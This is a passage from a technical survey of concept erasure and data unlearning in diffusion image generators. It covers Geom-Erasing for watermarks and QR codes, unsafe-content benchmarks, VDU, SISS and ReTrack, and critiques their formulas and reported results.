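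A larger set of images is more likely to include the unusual forms of a concept. If a form makes up 1% of the model's pictures of the concept, a random set of 50 images has a 61% chance of missing it, and a set of 200 still has a 13% chance. But an attacker can search for that form. Li and colleagues report cases in which parts of an erased object still appeared. They suspect that these parts never showed up in the images generated from the object's name because they are only loosely tied to it.

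The images need variety as well as number, because more images from the same prompt won't help with a form of the concept that the prompt never produces. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) make this case for prompts in *A Concept is More Than a Word*. Existing erasers might use only "a photo of Henry Cavill" to remove the actor. Pham and colleagues add contexts, such as the actor waving or wearing a red suit, and pair each prompt with the same scene showing a neutral replacement. They report better erasure and less damage to other concepts. For celebrities, they report an improvement of roughly 50% in a score given by a GPT model. They varied only text, but images generated from a single template probably have the same weakness.

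Images from an existing dataset can be chosen for variety. To erase Van Gogh's style, *Compensation-free Machine Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models by Eliminating the Mutual Information* (2026) takes three images of each of 20 objects, such as a cat, in that style from the public dataset UnlearnCanvas. The style is the only thing all 60 images share. This method needs a dataset already sorted by style and object, and one probably doesn't exist for broken bedrooms.

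A well-chosen set can also be smaller. *Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (2025) compares deleting training examples at random with selecting which ones to delete. Selection achieved the same effect with 15% to 72% fewer deletions. The tests used artificial data, toxic comments, spam messages and the classification of small photos, so the figures may not carry over to diffusion models. But a smaller forget set would be useful there, since many unlearning methods need more computation as the set grows.

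One method is to collect the images in rounds, taking later examples from what the partly corrected model still gets wrong. Yoon and colleagues did this with a model that usually drew a tench, a kind of fish, in an angler's hands, so that 69% of the images showed a human face. In each of three rounds, they labelled ten images with a face and ten without, retrained their classifier, and sampled again with its guidance. This reduced the share of images with a face to 2.2%, compared with 6.8% when they collected the same number of examples all at once from the original model.

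Collecting images in rounds works less well for content that is rare to begin with. Yoon and colleagues estimated that finding about ten more examples for a second round could require labelling around 1,000 images, so they did only one round for watermarks.

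## Can a model be taught to name and avoid a watermark?

If models draw watermarks because captions don't mention them, a developer could run a detector over the training images and add any watermarks it finds to the captions. A model trained on these captions might learn a name for the watermark, which a negative prompt could then use. Liu and colleagues developed this idea in October 2023 and published it at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024. They call their method Geom-Erasing ("Geom" is short for "geometric") because the captions also record where the watermark is.

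### From detector to caption

The idea of putting locations into captions comes from a method for adding objects to pictures. *GeoDiffusion* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) taught Stable Diffusion to draw street scenes with cars and pedestrians in chosen places. It divided the image into a grid and gave each cell a made-up word, called a location token. The prompt described each object by its type and the tokens for two opposite corners of the box around it. An object detector's average precision was 31.8 on these pictures, compared with 22.6 on pictures from the best earlier method and 48.2 on real photos. This is good evidence that Stable Diffusion can learn what location tokens mean.

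Geom-Erasing starts with a detector that estimates the confidence $p$ that a concept is present in each training image and locates it. For watermarks, Liu and colleagues used a public classifier from LAION, the group that assembled the web data behind Stable Diffusion. The classifier gives one score for the whole image, so they took the location from its activation map, which highlights the parts that contributed most to the score. They located stray text with a text-recognition program and trained a QR code detector on a public dataset.

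The next step changes the caption. Write $y$ for the original caption, $n$ for the concept's name, and $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_K$ for the tokens of the $K$ covered cells. With a confidence threshold $t$, the new caption is:

$$y' = \begin{cases} y & \text{if } p < t \\ y \oplus n \oplus \ell_1 \oplus \dots \oplus \ell_K & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. For example, if the cells of a 4 by 4 grid are numbered row by row from the top left, a watermark in the middle covers cells 6, 7, 10 and 11. The caption "a stunning white bathroom" would gain the word "watermark" and the four made-up words for those cells.

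The default grid is much finer, with 32 by 32 cells, and each marked image gets tokens for the 72 highest-scoring cells. Stable Diffusion's text encoder normally reads at most 77 tokens, so Liu and colleagues must have either extended it or lost part of the caption.

The model then trains on the new captions with the usual noise-prediction loss, except that covered cells are weighted differently from the rest. To generate a picture, the user puts the name and some location tokens into the negative prompt. Nobody knows in advance where a watermark would appear, so Liu and colleagues use tokens spread evenly over the grid, or random ones.

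### Training the network or only the tokens

In data removal, where a user fine-tunes a model on a contaminated collection, the whole network trains. The corrected captions should help here even without a negative prompt. Images with watermarks now have extra words in their captions, so a plain caption should lead to a clean image. The exceptions are the watermarks that the detector misses. If a share $b$ of the training images has the concept, and the detector flags a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, the share of images with plain captions that still have the concept is:

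$$\frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

If half of the images have watermarks and the detector is the hypothetical one from the previous section ($r = 0.9$, $f = 0.05$), the share of plain captions paired with a watermarked image falls from 50% to 9.5%.

This reasoning doesn't cover a collection in which every image has stray text. If the detector works well, nearly every caption gets the extra tokens, so the model rarely trains on a plain caption. A plain prompt can then produce a clean picture only if the model learns to connect the stray text with the tokens and still responds to plain prompts much as it did before.

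In model removal, the original model already draws watermarks, so some input probably produces them even though the word "watermark" doesn't. Training adjusts only the new tokens, using the 5,000 prompts that Liu and colleagues collected, so that the tokens help the frozen network predict the noise in watermarked images. With the default grid and 768 numbers per token, training changes about 790,000 numbers, while the denoising network has roughly 860 million weights.

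In this setting, Geom-Erasing finds a better negative prompt rather than erasing the concept from the network. The network doesn't change, so without the negative prompt it produces exactly what it did before.

### A formula that contradicts the text

Liu and colleagues write that covered cells should have a smaller weight in the loss, so that the model learns mainly from the clean parts of an image. Their project page, *Geom-Erasing*, describes the weighting in the same way. But their formula does the opposite. For a grid of $T$ cells, of which $K$ are covered, the weights are:

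$$w_{\text{covered}} = \frac{T}{K + \alpha(T-K)}, \qquad w_{\text{other}} = \frac{\alpha T}{K + \alpha(T-K)}$$

The weights add up to $T$, which keeps the overall size of the loss the same. A covered cell has $1/\alpha$ times the weight of any other cell, and the values of $\alpha$ in the experiments are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Covered cells therefore count more, not less. In the 4 by 4 example with $\alpha = 0.25$, the denominator is $4 + 0.25 \times 12 = 7$. If the two kinds of cell swap roles and the weights are rescaled, the denominator is $0.25 \times 4 + 12 = 13$:

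| Formula | Each of the 4 covered cells | Each of the 12 other cells |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 16/7 = 2.29 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| With the roles swapped | 4/13 = 0.31 | 16/13 = 1.23 |

The published formula gives the second row if $\alpha$ is 4. So either the two cases are swapped, or the reported $\alpha$ values are the reciprocals of the ones the formula needs. The same formula appears in the 2023 and 2024 versions of the paper.

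The mistake may come from GeoDiffusion. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave objects more weight than the background, because objects fill little of the picture but the model has to draw them well. In the simplest version of their scheme, each object cell has weight $w$ and each background cell has weight 1 before rescaling. Setting $w = 1/\alpha$ gives the formula Liu and colleagues published. Chen is a lead author of both papers, so the formula could have carried over from a task where objects were meant to get extra weight.

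The cell numbering has errors too. In the example, the watermark's edges are at grid lines 1 and 3 in each direction. That gives $K = 4$, but the published caption formula lists nine cells, and the inequalities in the weighting formula select only one. Given several slips of this kind, the authors quite possibly wrote the formula wrongly but used the intended weights in their code.

The results don't show which weights Liu and colleagues used. With 72 covered cells on the 32 by 32 grid and $\alpha = 0.25$, the covered part of a watermarked image would count 3.3 times as much as the same part of a clean image under the published formula, or about a quarter as much with the roles swapped. A difference that large should make watermarks clearly more common or clearly rarer, but when they added only the weighting, the watermark rate went from 30.4% to 29.4%. Perhaps the 72 cells, which cover 7%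 of the image, miss much of a typical watermark.

### Comparison with other methods

For data removal, Liu and colleagues used the Implicit Concept Dataset, which consists of the three collections described earlier: cartoons with QR codes, web photos with watermarks, and images with stray text. The QR codes are between a quarter and half as wide as the image and sometimes cover part of the cartoon character. The stray-text collection is the largest, with a million images. Each collection comes with clean test images, about 160 for the QR codes and 2,000 for text.

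They compared Geom-Erasing with the four methods that failed on watermarks earlier. Each cell below gives the ICR, with the FID in brackets; lower is better for both. The first column of results is for model removal, and the others are for data removal:

| Method | Watermarks, original model | QR codes | Watermarks | Stray text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 11.13% (9.05) | 74.59% (65.82) | 30.40% (7.59) | 71.84% (54.23) |
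| ESD | 11.28% (9.49) | 17.64% (90.97) | 28.98% (7.64) | 38.08% (60.56) |
| Forget-Me-Not | 10.83% (10.05) | 80.42% (71.76) | 30.76% (7.79) | 74.75% (57.38) |
| Negative prompt | 11.13% (9.12) | 59.64% (69.31) | 27.71% (7.54) | 65.63% (52.13) |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 9.92% (9.87) | 70.25% (80.05) | 32.56% (8.56) | 66.08% (55.36) |
| Geom-Erasing | 7.31% (8.34) | 5.38% (41.41) | 5.02% (6.99) | 13.48% (38.74) |

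Geom-Erasing has the lowest ICR and FID in every column. The differences in data removal are large, and no other method had much effect on watermarks. The FID figures for QR codes are only rough, because 160 reference images are far too few for a reliable estimate.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair because the other methods receive only a word, while Geom-Erasing receives a detector's results for its training images. The comparison shows that detector labels are much more useful than the word, but not that Geom-Erasing makes the best use of them.

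The improvement in model removal is much smaller, with about two-thirds of the detected watermarks remaining. The true reduction may be larger if many detections are false alarms. For example, if false alarms made up five percentage points both before and after, real watermarks would have fallen from about 6% to 2%.

Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by multiplying FID by ICR. This is a poor summary of performance, since a model that produced only grey squares would score zero, the best possible result.

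### Which parts of the method matter?

To find out what each part contributes, Liu and colleagues ran further experiments on data removal with watermarks. The last row gives the oracle model, fine-tuned on clean photos, for comparison:

| Training | Negative prompt | ICR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions | None | 30.40% | 7.59 |
| Loss weighting only | None | 29.38% | 6.46 |
| Name in captions | None | 17.04% | 7.06 |
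| Locations in captions | None | 11.18% | 6.97 |
| Name and locations | None | 7.36% | 6.81 |
| Name, locations and weighting | None | 7.23% | 6.42 |
| Name, locations and weighting | Name | 7.03% | 6.15 |
| Name, locations and weighting | Name and evenly spread locations | 5.02% | 6.99 |
| Name, locations and weighting | Name and random locations | 4.98% | 7.12 |
| Oracle model | None | 7.13% | 6.93 |

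Correcting the captions accounted for most of the reduction in watermarks. With the name and locations in the captions, the model produced hardly more watermarks than the oracle model, even though half of its training photos were watermarked. The negative prompt lowered the rate by only about two more percentage points. That further drop suggests that false alarms don't explain all of the oracle model's 7%, unless the negative prompt also makes false alarms less likely.

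Liu and colleagues also show attention maps for the word "watermark" that highlight the watermark after training, which they didn't do in the original model. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that the model has learned what the word refers to. A stronger test would be to repeat the 1,000-sample experiment described earlier and see whether asking for a watermark now produces one.

It is less clear that the model needs information about the watermark's location. Location tokens worked better than the name, but they appeared only in the captions of marked images, so they also indicated that a watermark was present. There were also 72 of them, and that many extra tokens may have more influence than one ordinary word. Adding the same 72 meaningless tokens to the caption of every marked image could test this.

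The test with inaccurate locations gives some evidence that position matters. Removal kept working until the overlap between the true and shifted areas fell to about 0.4, and then got worse. If only the number of tokens mattered, shifting them should have made no difference. But the noise in this test had a standard deviation of at most two grid cells, or 16 pixels in a picture 256 pixels wide. So the test shows that the method tolerates small errors in position, but it doesn't show whether the method would work with a detector that often picks the wrong part of the image.

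The choice of grid had a surprisingly large effect:

| Grid | Cells marked per image | ICR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 18.26% | 6.78 |
| 16 × 16 | 16 | 15.45% | 6.53 |
| 32 × 32 | 64 | 12.64% | 6.51 |
| 32 × 32 | 72 | 7.36% | 6.81 |
| 32 × 32 | 80 | 7.35% | 6.92 |
| 64 × 64 | 150 | 16.47% | 7.29 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that a finer grid locates the watermark better, but that too many tokens dilute the rest of the caption. That could explain why the 64 by 64 grid did worse, but not why going from 64 to 72 cells nearly halved the watermark rate while going from 72 to 80 didn't change it. Results may vary a lot between training runs, in which case small differences in these tables mean little. If Liu and colleagues chose the 72-cell setting because it gave the best result on the test images, the main figures may also be slightly too good.

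### Does removing watermarks make the pictures better?

Liu and colleagues argue that it does, because FID usually fell along with the watermark rate. Part of the drop in FID is expected because the reference images have no watermarks, so a model that draws fewer of them will be closer to the references even if nothing else in its pictures improves.

Training the oracle model on clean photos lowered FID from 7.59 to 6.93, which gives an idea of the size of this effect. Loss weighting alone lowered it more, to 6.46, yet left nearly all the watermarks in place, so most of its gain must have another cause. Liu and colleagues say weighting lets the model learn the other regions better, but the contradiction in the formula makes this hard to assess.

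Their claim to have beaten the oracle model on FID holds without a negative prompt (6.42) and with only the name in the negative prompt (6.15). Adding locations lowers the watermark rate to 5% but raises FID to 6.99, slightly worse than the oracle model. No single setting has both the best FID and the lowest watermark rate.

In model removal, the standard is the original model, so the natural comparison is between pictures generated from the same prompt and random seed with and without the negative prompt. Liu and colleagues show such pairs, and most of the content looks unchanged. But they measured FID against real photos, which is the wrong metric here because it doesn't measure how much individual pictures changed.

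### Unsafe content

Liu and colleagues used the same approach on unsafe content, with the network frozen. On I2P, the share of images that classifiers flagged as unsafe fell from 39% to 9%, compared with 19% for ESD, 16% for a negative prompt and 13% for Safe Latent Diffusion. Liu and colleagues therefore describe their result as the best to date.

However, an earlier method had already reached 9% at its strongest setting. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) introduced both I2P and a way of steering sampling away from a list of 20 unsafe terms, such as "violence" and "nudity". The 13% is for the second strongest of the four settings tested. In each of I2P's seven categories, Geom-Erasing and the strongest setting are within two percentage points of each other. The strongest setting changes pictures more than the weaker ones do, but Liu and colleagues have no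 FID for I2P, so it is unclear from these results which of the two methods harms image quality less.

It may also be impossible to measure much improvement below 9%. Schramowski and colleagues say the classifiers' false positive rate roughly equals the rates at their strongest setting. Most of the remaining images may therefore be harmless, and a method with a true rate near zero could still score 9%.

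The experiment isn't a strong test of location tokens either. Liu and colleagues had locations only for sexual content, where the rate fell from 30% to 5%. For self-harm, the tokens indicated only that the content was present, and the rate fell just as sharply, from 40% to 6%. The training images also came from the I2P prompts, and they don't describe separate test prompts. If they tested on the same prompts, the rate on new ones may be higher than 9%.

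### Who controls the negative prompt?

As with any negative prompt, a user who has the weights can leave this one out. In model removal, doing so brings back the full 11% watermark rate. In data removal, the rate rises only from 5.02% to 7.23%, because most of the change is in the weights.

The QR-code and stray-text results probably don't depend on a negative prompt. In an earlier version of the paper, Liu and colleagues gave the watermark result as 7.24%, the figure without a negative prompt. They later replaced it with 5.02% but left the QR-code and stray-text figures unchanged.

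A company that runs the model on its own servers can add the negative prompt to every request. It could instead run the detector on each finished picture, discard those with a watermark and try again. At a watermark rate of 11%, it would have to generate about 12.5% more pictures, and the detector would find no watermarks in the pictures users received. It would have to generate even more for prompts like "vector art". Learned tokens avoid these repeated attempts, but both methods require a detector.

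A developer who wants to release the weights could instead fine-tune the model on clean photos. The oracle model started from the same Stable Diffusion and reached 7.13% without a negative prompt, about the same as the 7.31% the learned tokens reached with one. But fine-tuning on 160,000 photos also changes much else in the model, so it would be a poor choice for someone who wants to remove only the watermarks.

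The obvious alternative is filtering, in which a user with a detector deletes the marked images and trains on the rest. That would leave 80,000 of the 160,000 photos in the watermark dataset. The oracle model apparently had the full number, so its result may slightly overstate how well filtering would work. If every image has text, filtering leaves nothing to train on. Geom-Erasing is most useful in cases like this, where it cut the rate from 72% to 13%.

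### Later work on implicit concepts

*A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Concept Mining in Text-to-image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents Geom-Erasing as part of a move from concepts that models recognise easily to ones they don't. But some later papers use "implicit concept" in a way that leaves out the hard cases. *SPEED* counts nudity on I2P as an implicit concept, and *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) follows its set-up. Both add prompts that attackers have designed to bring the nudity back, which makes the test harder in one respect. But SPEED can erase nudity by name, so good results on this test are weak evidence that a method can erase watermarks or QR codes.

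*Detect-and-Guide* (2025) is closer to Geom-Erasing in method. It also learns new tokens, without changing the network, from a small set of images with the unsafe regions marked. The tokens' attention maps then show where unsafe content is forming during sampling, and the method edits only those regions, so it doesn't need location tokens across the whole picture. A developer would probably need a different starting point for watermarks, because Detect-and-Guide's tokens start from the words "nude person", which already draw some attention to the right area, while "watermark" does not.

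### Correcting the data before training

Developers of new image generators use similar ideas when preparing training data. For *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's researchers had a captioning model record watermarks and QR codes in a separate structured description of each image. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), the developers keep the results of text and watermark detection so that later captions can include them. Recording watermarks this way resembles the caption step in Geom-Erasing, but happens before the model has learned to draw watermarks from plain captions.

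ByteDance's *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stricter form of loss weighting. For the previous version of the model, the developers excluded images with watermarks, subtitles and similar defects, which made up about 35% of the collection. For version 3.0, they keep an image if the defects cover less than 20% of it, and leave the defective area out of the loss. This is equivalent to setting $\alpha$ to zero in the corrected weights above. In the 4 by 4 example, the covered cells would have a weight of 0 and the others 1.33. The change enlarged the usable training set by 21.7%, which suggests that about two-fifths of the excluded images were restored.

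All of these methods still need a way to find the defects. Liu and colleagues list their reliance on specialised detectors as a limitation, although they say suitable ones are easy to find. That is true for watermarks and text, but not for something like the "broken" bedrooms in the previous section. Seedream 3.0's developers trained their own detector on 15,000 hand-labelled images.

Even for watermarks, one detector may not be enough. *MONET* (2026), an open collection of captioned images, removed 2.70 million images using its own watermark detector. The LAION classifier, which Liu and colleagues used, then flagged about 660,000 more. Some of those may be false alarms, but correcting captions with only the first detector would have left any real watermarks among them unmentioned.

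## Can a model forget from unwanted images alone?

Someone who has a set of unwanted images but no detector for Geom-Erasing could try the simpler approach of training the model to be bad at producing them. Gradient ascent does this by raising the noise-prediction error that ordinary training lowers, which should make the images in the forget set less likely. *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) describes gradient ascent as a key component of methods for removing particular training images.

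An unwanted image also contains much that the model should keep. If a watermark covers 7% of a photo of a bathroom, most of the error comes from the rest of the picture, such as the tiles and the taps. Gradient ascent raises the error wherever that is easiest, and the error has no upper limit at which training would stop. In *Data Unlearning in Diffusion Models*, Alberti, Hasanaliyev and colleagues (2025) tried gradient ascent on a model of celebrity portraits, removing one portrait at a time. Within 60 updates, FID rose from 30.3 to 334.3, so trying to forget one photo ruined the model's pictures of everyone else.

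Better methods also use information about what to keep, which can come from the images the user didn't select, the original weights, or a retain set.

### Subtracting a feature

Moon and colleagues' method also uses the unselected images. It works on GANs and VAEs, the two older families of generator, which turn a vector of random numbers $z$ into a picture. The same vector always gives the same picture. Moon and colleagues represent the feature by $z_e$, the difference between the average vectors of the selected and unselected images. Subtracting the averages cancels out whatever the two groups have in common.

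The projection of $z$ onto $z_e$ measures how strongly a picture shows the feature. Moon and colleagues set a threshold $t$ from the average projections of the selected and unselected images. If a random vector falls below the threshold, the edited generator trains to reproduce the original generator's picture. Otherwise it trains to produce what the original generator draws from a shifted vector:

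$$\hat z = z - (\text{proj}(z) - t)\, z_e$$

Suppose a generator's vectors have only two numbers, with $z = (2, 1)$, a feature direction of $(1, 0)$ and a threshold of 0.5. The projection is 2, which exceeds the threshold by 1.5, so the shifted vector is $(0.5, 1)$. The edited generator learns to draw for $(2, 1)$ what the original drew for $(0.5, 1)$. The second number, which might control hair colour, stays the same.

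The formula works this way only if the direction has length 1. With a direction of $(2, 0)$, the projection is still 2, but the formula moves the vector to $(-1, 1)$, far past the threshold. The published formula omits the necessary scaling, though the code may include it.

On StyleGAN, the method removed most of each feature:

| Feature | Share of faces before | Share after | FID before | FID after |
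|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beard | 21.96% | 1.37% | 20.93 | 25.12 |
| Glasses | 6.16% | 0.19% | 20.86 | 23.86 |
| Fringe | 4.48% | 0.26% | 20.97 | 25.88 |
| Hat | 2.10% | 0.12% | 21.00 | 24.75 |

Some increase in FID is unavoidable because the reference photos still include the feature. But FID rose almost as much for hats as for beards, which were ten times as common, so most of the increase probably comes from the fine-tuning itself. The 13 participants in the glasses experiment did not notice a loss of quality. Out of 50 pairs of pictures, they preferred the original generator's picture in about 15 and the edited one's in about 15, and saw no difference in the rest.

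Moon and colleagues also trained oracle models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos with labelled features. The method cut the share of a GAN's faces with a fringe from 6.74% to 0.42%, compared with 0.49% for the oracle model. It did less well on beards in a VAE, where 2.41% of faces still had them, compared with 1.09% for the oracle.

The direction can include a second feature, as with glasses and age. The projection also makes mistakes, so some faces without a beard will be treated as if they had one. Given a random image with the feature and a random image without it, the projection ranks the two correctly 81% to 94% of the time, depending on the generator and the feature.

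The edited generator can still draw the feature if someone searches for inputs that produce it. Moon and colleagues used a classifier to find small changes to $z$ that bring back a fringe. Under this attack, 5.54% of the edited generator's faces had a fringe, compared with 14.28% of the original generator's. The edited generator's rate under attack was still higher than the original's rate without one, which was 3.54%.

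The same subtraction would be hard to use on Stable Diffusion. Its starting noise also affects the picture, but the average noise behind watermarked pictures probably differs very little from the average behind clean ones.

### Lowering the likelihood while holding on to the weights

Variational Diffusion Unlearning, or VDU, applies gradient ascent to a diffusion model and limits the damage by keeping the weights near their original values. Panda, M S and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning in Diffusion models under Data Constraints*, derive it from Bayes' rule. Write $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the rest of the training data. If the images are independent draws, then:

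$$P(\theta \mid D_r) \propto \frac{P(\theta \mid D_r, D_f)}{P(D_f \mid \theta)}$$

The left side is the probability of each possible set of weights for a model trained without the forget set. The numerator is the corresponding probability for the original model, and dividing it by the likelihood of the forget set removes that set's contribution. ESD's formula is similar, but it divides the probability of an image rather than of the weights.

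Panda and colleagues then assume that each weight $\theta_i$ of the original model has its own normal distribution, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Taking logarithms and replacing the likelihood with the noise-prediction error gives a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[k_t \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2\right] + \gamma \sum_i \frac{(\theta_i - \mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

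Here $x_t$ is a noisy image from the forget set, and $k_t$ depends only on the amount of noise. The first term is gradient ascent. The second penalises changes to the weights, especially to weights that vary little between trained models. Moving a weight by 0.02 adds 2 to the penalty if its standard deviation is 0.01, but only 0.02 if its standard deviation is 0.1. Panda and colleagues added $\gamma$ to set the balance between the terms.

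Panda and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the derivation. The noise-prediction error gives only a lower bound on the likelihood, and training can lower that bound without making the images less likely. The case for the method therefore depends on experiments.

Most of the experiments remove a whole class from models trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or small photos (CIFAR-10 and tinyImageNet). VDU sees only images of the unwanted class. The table gives the percentage of unwanted images removed, with the FID in brackets:

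| Class | Fine-tuning on the other classes | VDU | ESD without a retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 90% (5.9) | 75% (14.4) | 57% (66.2) |
| Digit 8 | 94% (6.2) | 69% (38.2) | 33% (55.7) |
| Automobile | 88% (9.0) | 61% (30.9) | 9% (73.5) |
| Ship | 93% (10.7) | 72% (24.5) | 58% (77.1) |
| Fish | 83% (13.8) | 59% (29.9) | 42% (45.2) |
| Butcher shop | 83% (16.8) | 67% (24.2) | 9% (39.5) |

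VDU did better than ESD, but it left between a quarter and two-fifths of the unwanted images. Longer training removes more of them but also does more harm to image quality. After five passes through the forget set instead of one, the digit 1 was gone, but FID had reached 218.8.

Simply fine-tuning on the other classes worked better in every case. Panda and colleagues agree that it is the best choice when those images are available, and they designed VDU for when they aren't. Even a few of these images help a lot. Fine-tuning the model on 50 images from each remaining class after VDU raised the removal of the digit 1 to 89% and lowered FID to 7.5.

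Their rules also excluded images sampled from the model itself. That restriction would rarely apply to watermarks, because anyone who can run Stable Diffusion can generate clean pictures with it and use them as a retain set.

VDU was less effective at removing features that occupy only part of an image. On a diffusion model trained on CelebA, it removed 44% of hats, 47% of fringes and 58% of glasses, while FID rose from 17.8 to between 23 and 27. Moon and colleagues removed 94% of fringes from a GAN also trained on CelebA. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it is consistent with the idea that unselected images help to separate a fringe from the rest of a face.

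Panda and colleagues also removed cars and Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion. They used ChatGPT to write the prompts for the forget set and version 1.1 of the model to generate 650 images for each target. The CLIP score fell on all five prompts they report, for example from 0.358 to 0.259 for a barn in Van Gogh's style. But the score would also fall if the images got worse, and they give no measurements for prompts without the target.

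### Does this method need several trained models?

Measuring how much each weight varies between trained models, as VDU does, takes more than one model. *ReTrack* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) left VDU out of its comparison because the method needs several independently trained models. Training Stable Diffusion five times would cost far more than the problem is worth.

Panda and colleagues had already tested a cheaper alternative. They saved checkpoints, copies of the weights, near the end of a single training run and estimated the variances from those. With four checkpoints, the results were almost as good as with four separate runs:

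| Class | Four training runs | Four checkpoints from one run |
|---|---|---|
| Digit 1 | 78% (13.2) | 73% (12.2) |
| Ship | 75% (28.8) | 73% (29.8) |
| Butcher shop | 66% (26.5) | 63% (27.9) |

The Stable Diffusion experiments used the four public versions from 1.1 to 1.4. These are less suitable because the developers changed the training data after version 1.1, so some of the variation between their weights comes from the new data.

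The variances may not matter much. When Panda and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0, which removes the penalty on the weights, FID stayed at about 14 for the digit 1 and rose only from 24.2 to 25.7 for the butcher shop, though it rose from 24.5 to 45.7 for the ship. The percentage removed changed by only a few points. For the digit and the butcher shop, the short training and low learning rate probably did more than the penalty to protect the model.

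So the objection is too strong for a developer who has saved checkpoints. It still applies to someone who has only the final weights.

### Forgetting particular photographs

Alberti and colleagues have a different goal, which they call data unlearning. They want a model that has memorised a training photo to behave as if it had never been trained on that photo, while everything else stays the same.

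Their method, Subtracted Importance Sampled Scores (SISS), combines ordinary training on a retain set with gradient ascent on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}(\theta)$$

Computing both parts normally takes two passes through the network. SISS needs only one because it uses importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another and corrects the result with weights. For each update, SISS picks an image $x$ to keep and an image $a$ to forget, and adds noise to one of them at random. The result is a noisy image $m$, for which the network makes one prediction. The loss compares that prediction with the noise that would lead back to $x$ and with the noise that would lead back to $a$. The weight for $x$ is:

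$$w_x = \frac{q(m \mid x)}{\tfrac12 q(m \mid x) + \tfrac12 q(m \mid a)}$$

Here $q(m \mid x)$ is the probability density of getting $m$ by adding noise to $x$. The weight for $a$ has $q(m \mid a)$ in the numerator. If $m$ is nine times as likely to have come from $x$ as from $a$, the weights are 1.8 for $x$ and 0.2 for $a$, so the update mostly teaches the model to keep $x$. No weight can exceed 2, which helps keep training stable.

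SISS also scales the forgetting part's gradient to about 10% of the size of the other part's gradient. Alberti and colleagues prove that, with this scaling and small enough steps, each update still improves the model on the retain set. The proof doesn't guarantee that the model forgets anything, so they tested forgetting separately.

They used CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity portraits, and removed six of them in separate experiments. To check whether the model still remembered a portrait, they added a moderate amount of noise to it and had the model restore it. A copy-detection network then scored how similar the result was to the original:

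| Method | Similarity to the forgotten portrait | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.87 | 30.3 |
| Training on the retain set only | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| SISS | 0.36 | 25.1 |
| SISS with two passes | 0.32 | 20.1 |
| Gradient ascent only | 0.02 | 334.3 |

Training on the retain set had no effect on the model's memory of an individual portrait, although it had worked well for whole classes in Panda and colleagues' experiments. The two-pass version of SISS did slightly better than the standard one, so importance sampling saves computation but isn't why the method works.

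Alberti and colleagues also tested 45 prompts that make Stable Diffusion reproduce a training photo. For each prompt, they generated 128 images and sorted them into copies of the photo, which became the forget set, and other pictures, which became the retain set. If a prompt produced only copies, they first had to alter it by hand. SISS succeeded on almost 90% of the prompts, where success meant that none of 16 new images was a copy and the quality stayed acceptable. But with only 16 images, a model that still produced the copy 17% of the time would pass about one test in 20.

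### Sending the model to a different image

Gradient ascent moves the model away from an image without giving it anything else to draw. ReTrack, Shi and colleagues' method, gives it a new destination. It adds noise to an image from the forget set and trains the model to restore similar images from the retain set. If $x_t$ is the noisy image and $b$ is an image to keep, the prediction should be:

$$\epsilon' = \frac{x_t - \alpha_t b}{\sigma_t}$$

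Suppose each image is a single number, and the model should forget 2 and keep 3. With $\alpha_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and noise of 0.5, the noisy image is $0.8 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.9$. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict 0.5, which leads back to 2. ReTrack teaches it to predict $(1.9 - 2.4)/0.6 = -0.83$, which leads to 3.

In practice, Shi and colleagues use the ten images in the retain set closest to the forgotten one, giving more weight to those more likely to have produced the noisy image. Using one neighbour or 1,000 gave nearly the same results. They also mix in ordinary training on the retain set. Leaving this out worsened FID from 2.1 to 14.2 in an experiment with digits.

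Shi and colleagues claim that their forgetting loss, before they limit it to ten neighbours, equals the ordinary loss on the retain set. The proof is wrong because it assumes that noisy images from the forget set have the same distribution as noisy images from the retain set. But for any given noisy image, the same prediction minimizes both losses. A network flexible enough to learn every prediction perfectly would therefore end up the same with either loss, which is probably what matters.

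ReTrack forgot more than SISS in three tests, each with 40 to 60 updates:

| Test | Original model | SISS | ReTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of T-shirts among digits | 0.825% | 0.053% | 0.000% |
| Similarity to a CelebA-HQ portrait | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Similarity to a CIFAR-10 photo | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

FID was also slightly better with ReTrack. The difference on portraits is uncertain because results varied a lot between the ten portraits tested.

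The ranking can change when a model has to forget many images in turn. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Sequential Reappearance in Diffusion Data-Point Unlearning*, removed 300 portraits one after another from the same model. By the end, 50% of the portraits ReTrack had removed had reappeared, compared with 8% for SISS. ReTrack did better on 30 memorised images in Stable Diffusion, where 7% reappeared, compared with 22% for SISS.

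Kim and colleagues found that a portrait was more likely to return if the model could still easily restore a slightly altered version of it. At each update, their method looks for the altered version that the model can restore most easily and trains the model to forget that version instead. Only 3% of the 300 portraits then came back, although each removal took 16 minutes. They studied individual images, but someone who removes several features from one model would be wise to check that the earlier ones are still gone.

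### When does forgetting images remove a feature?

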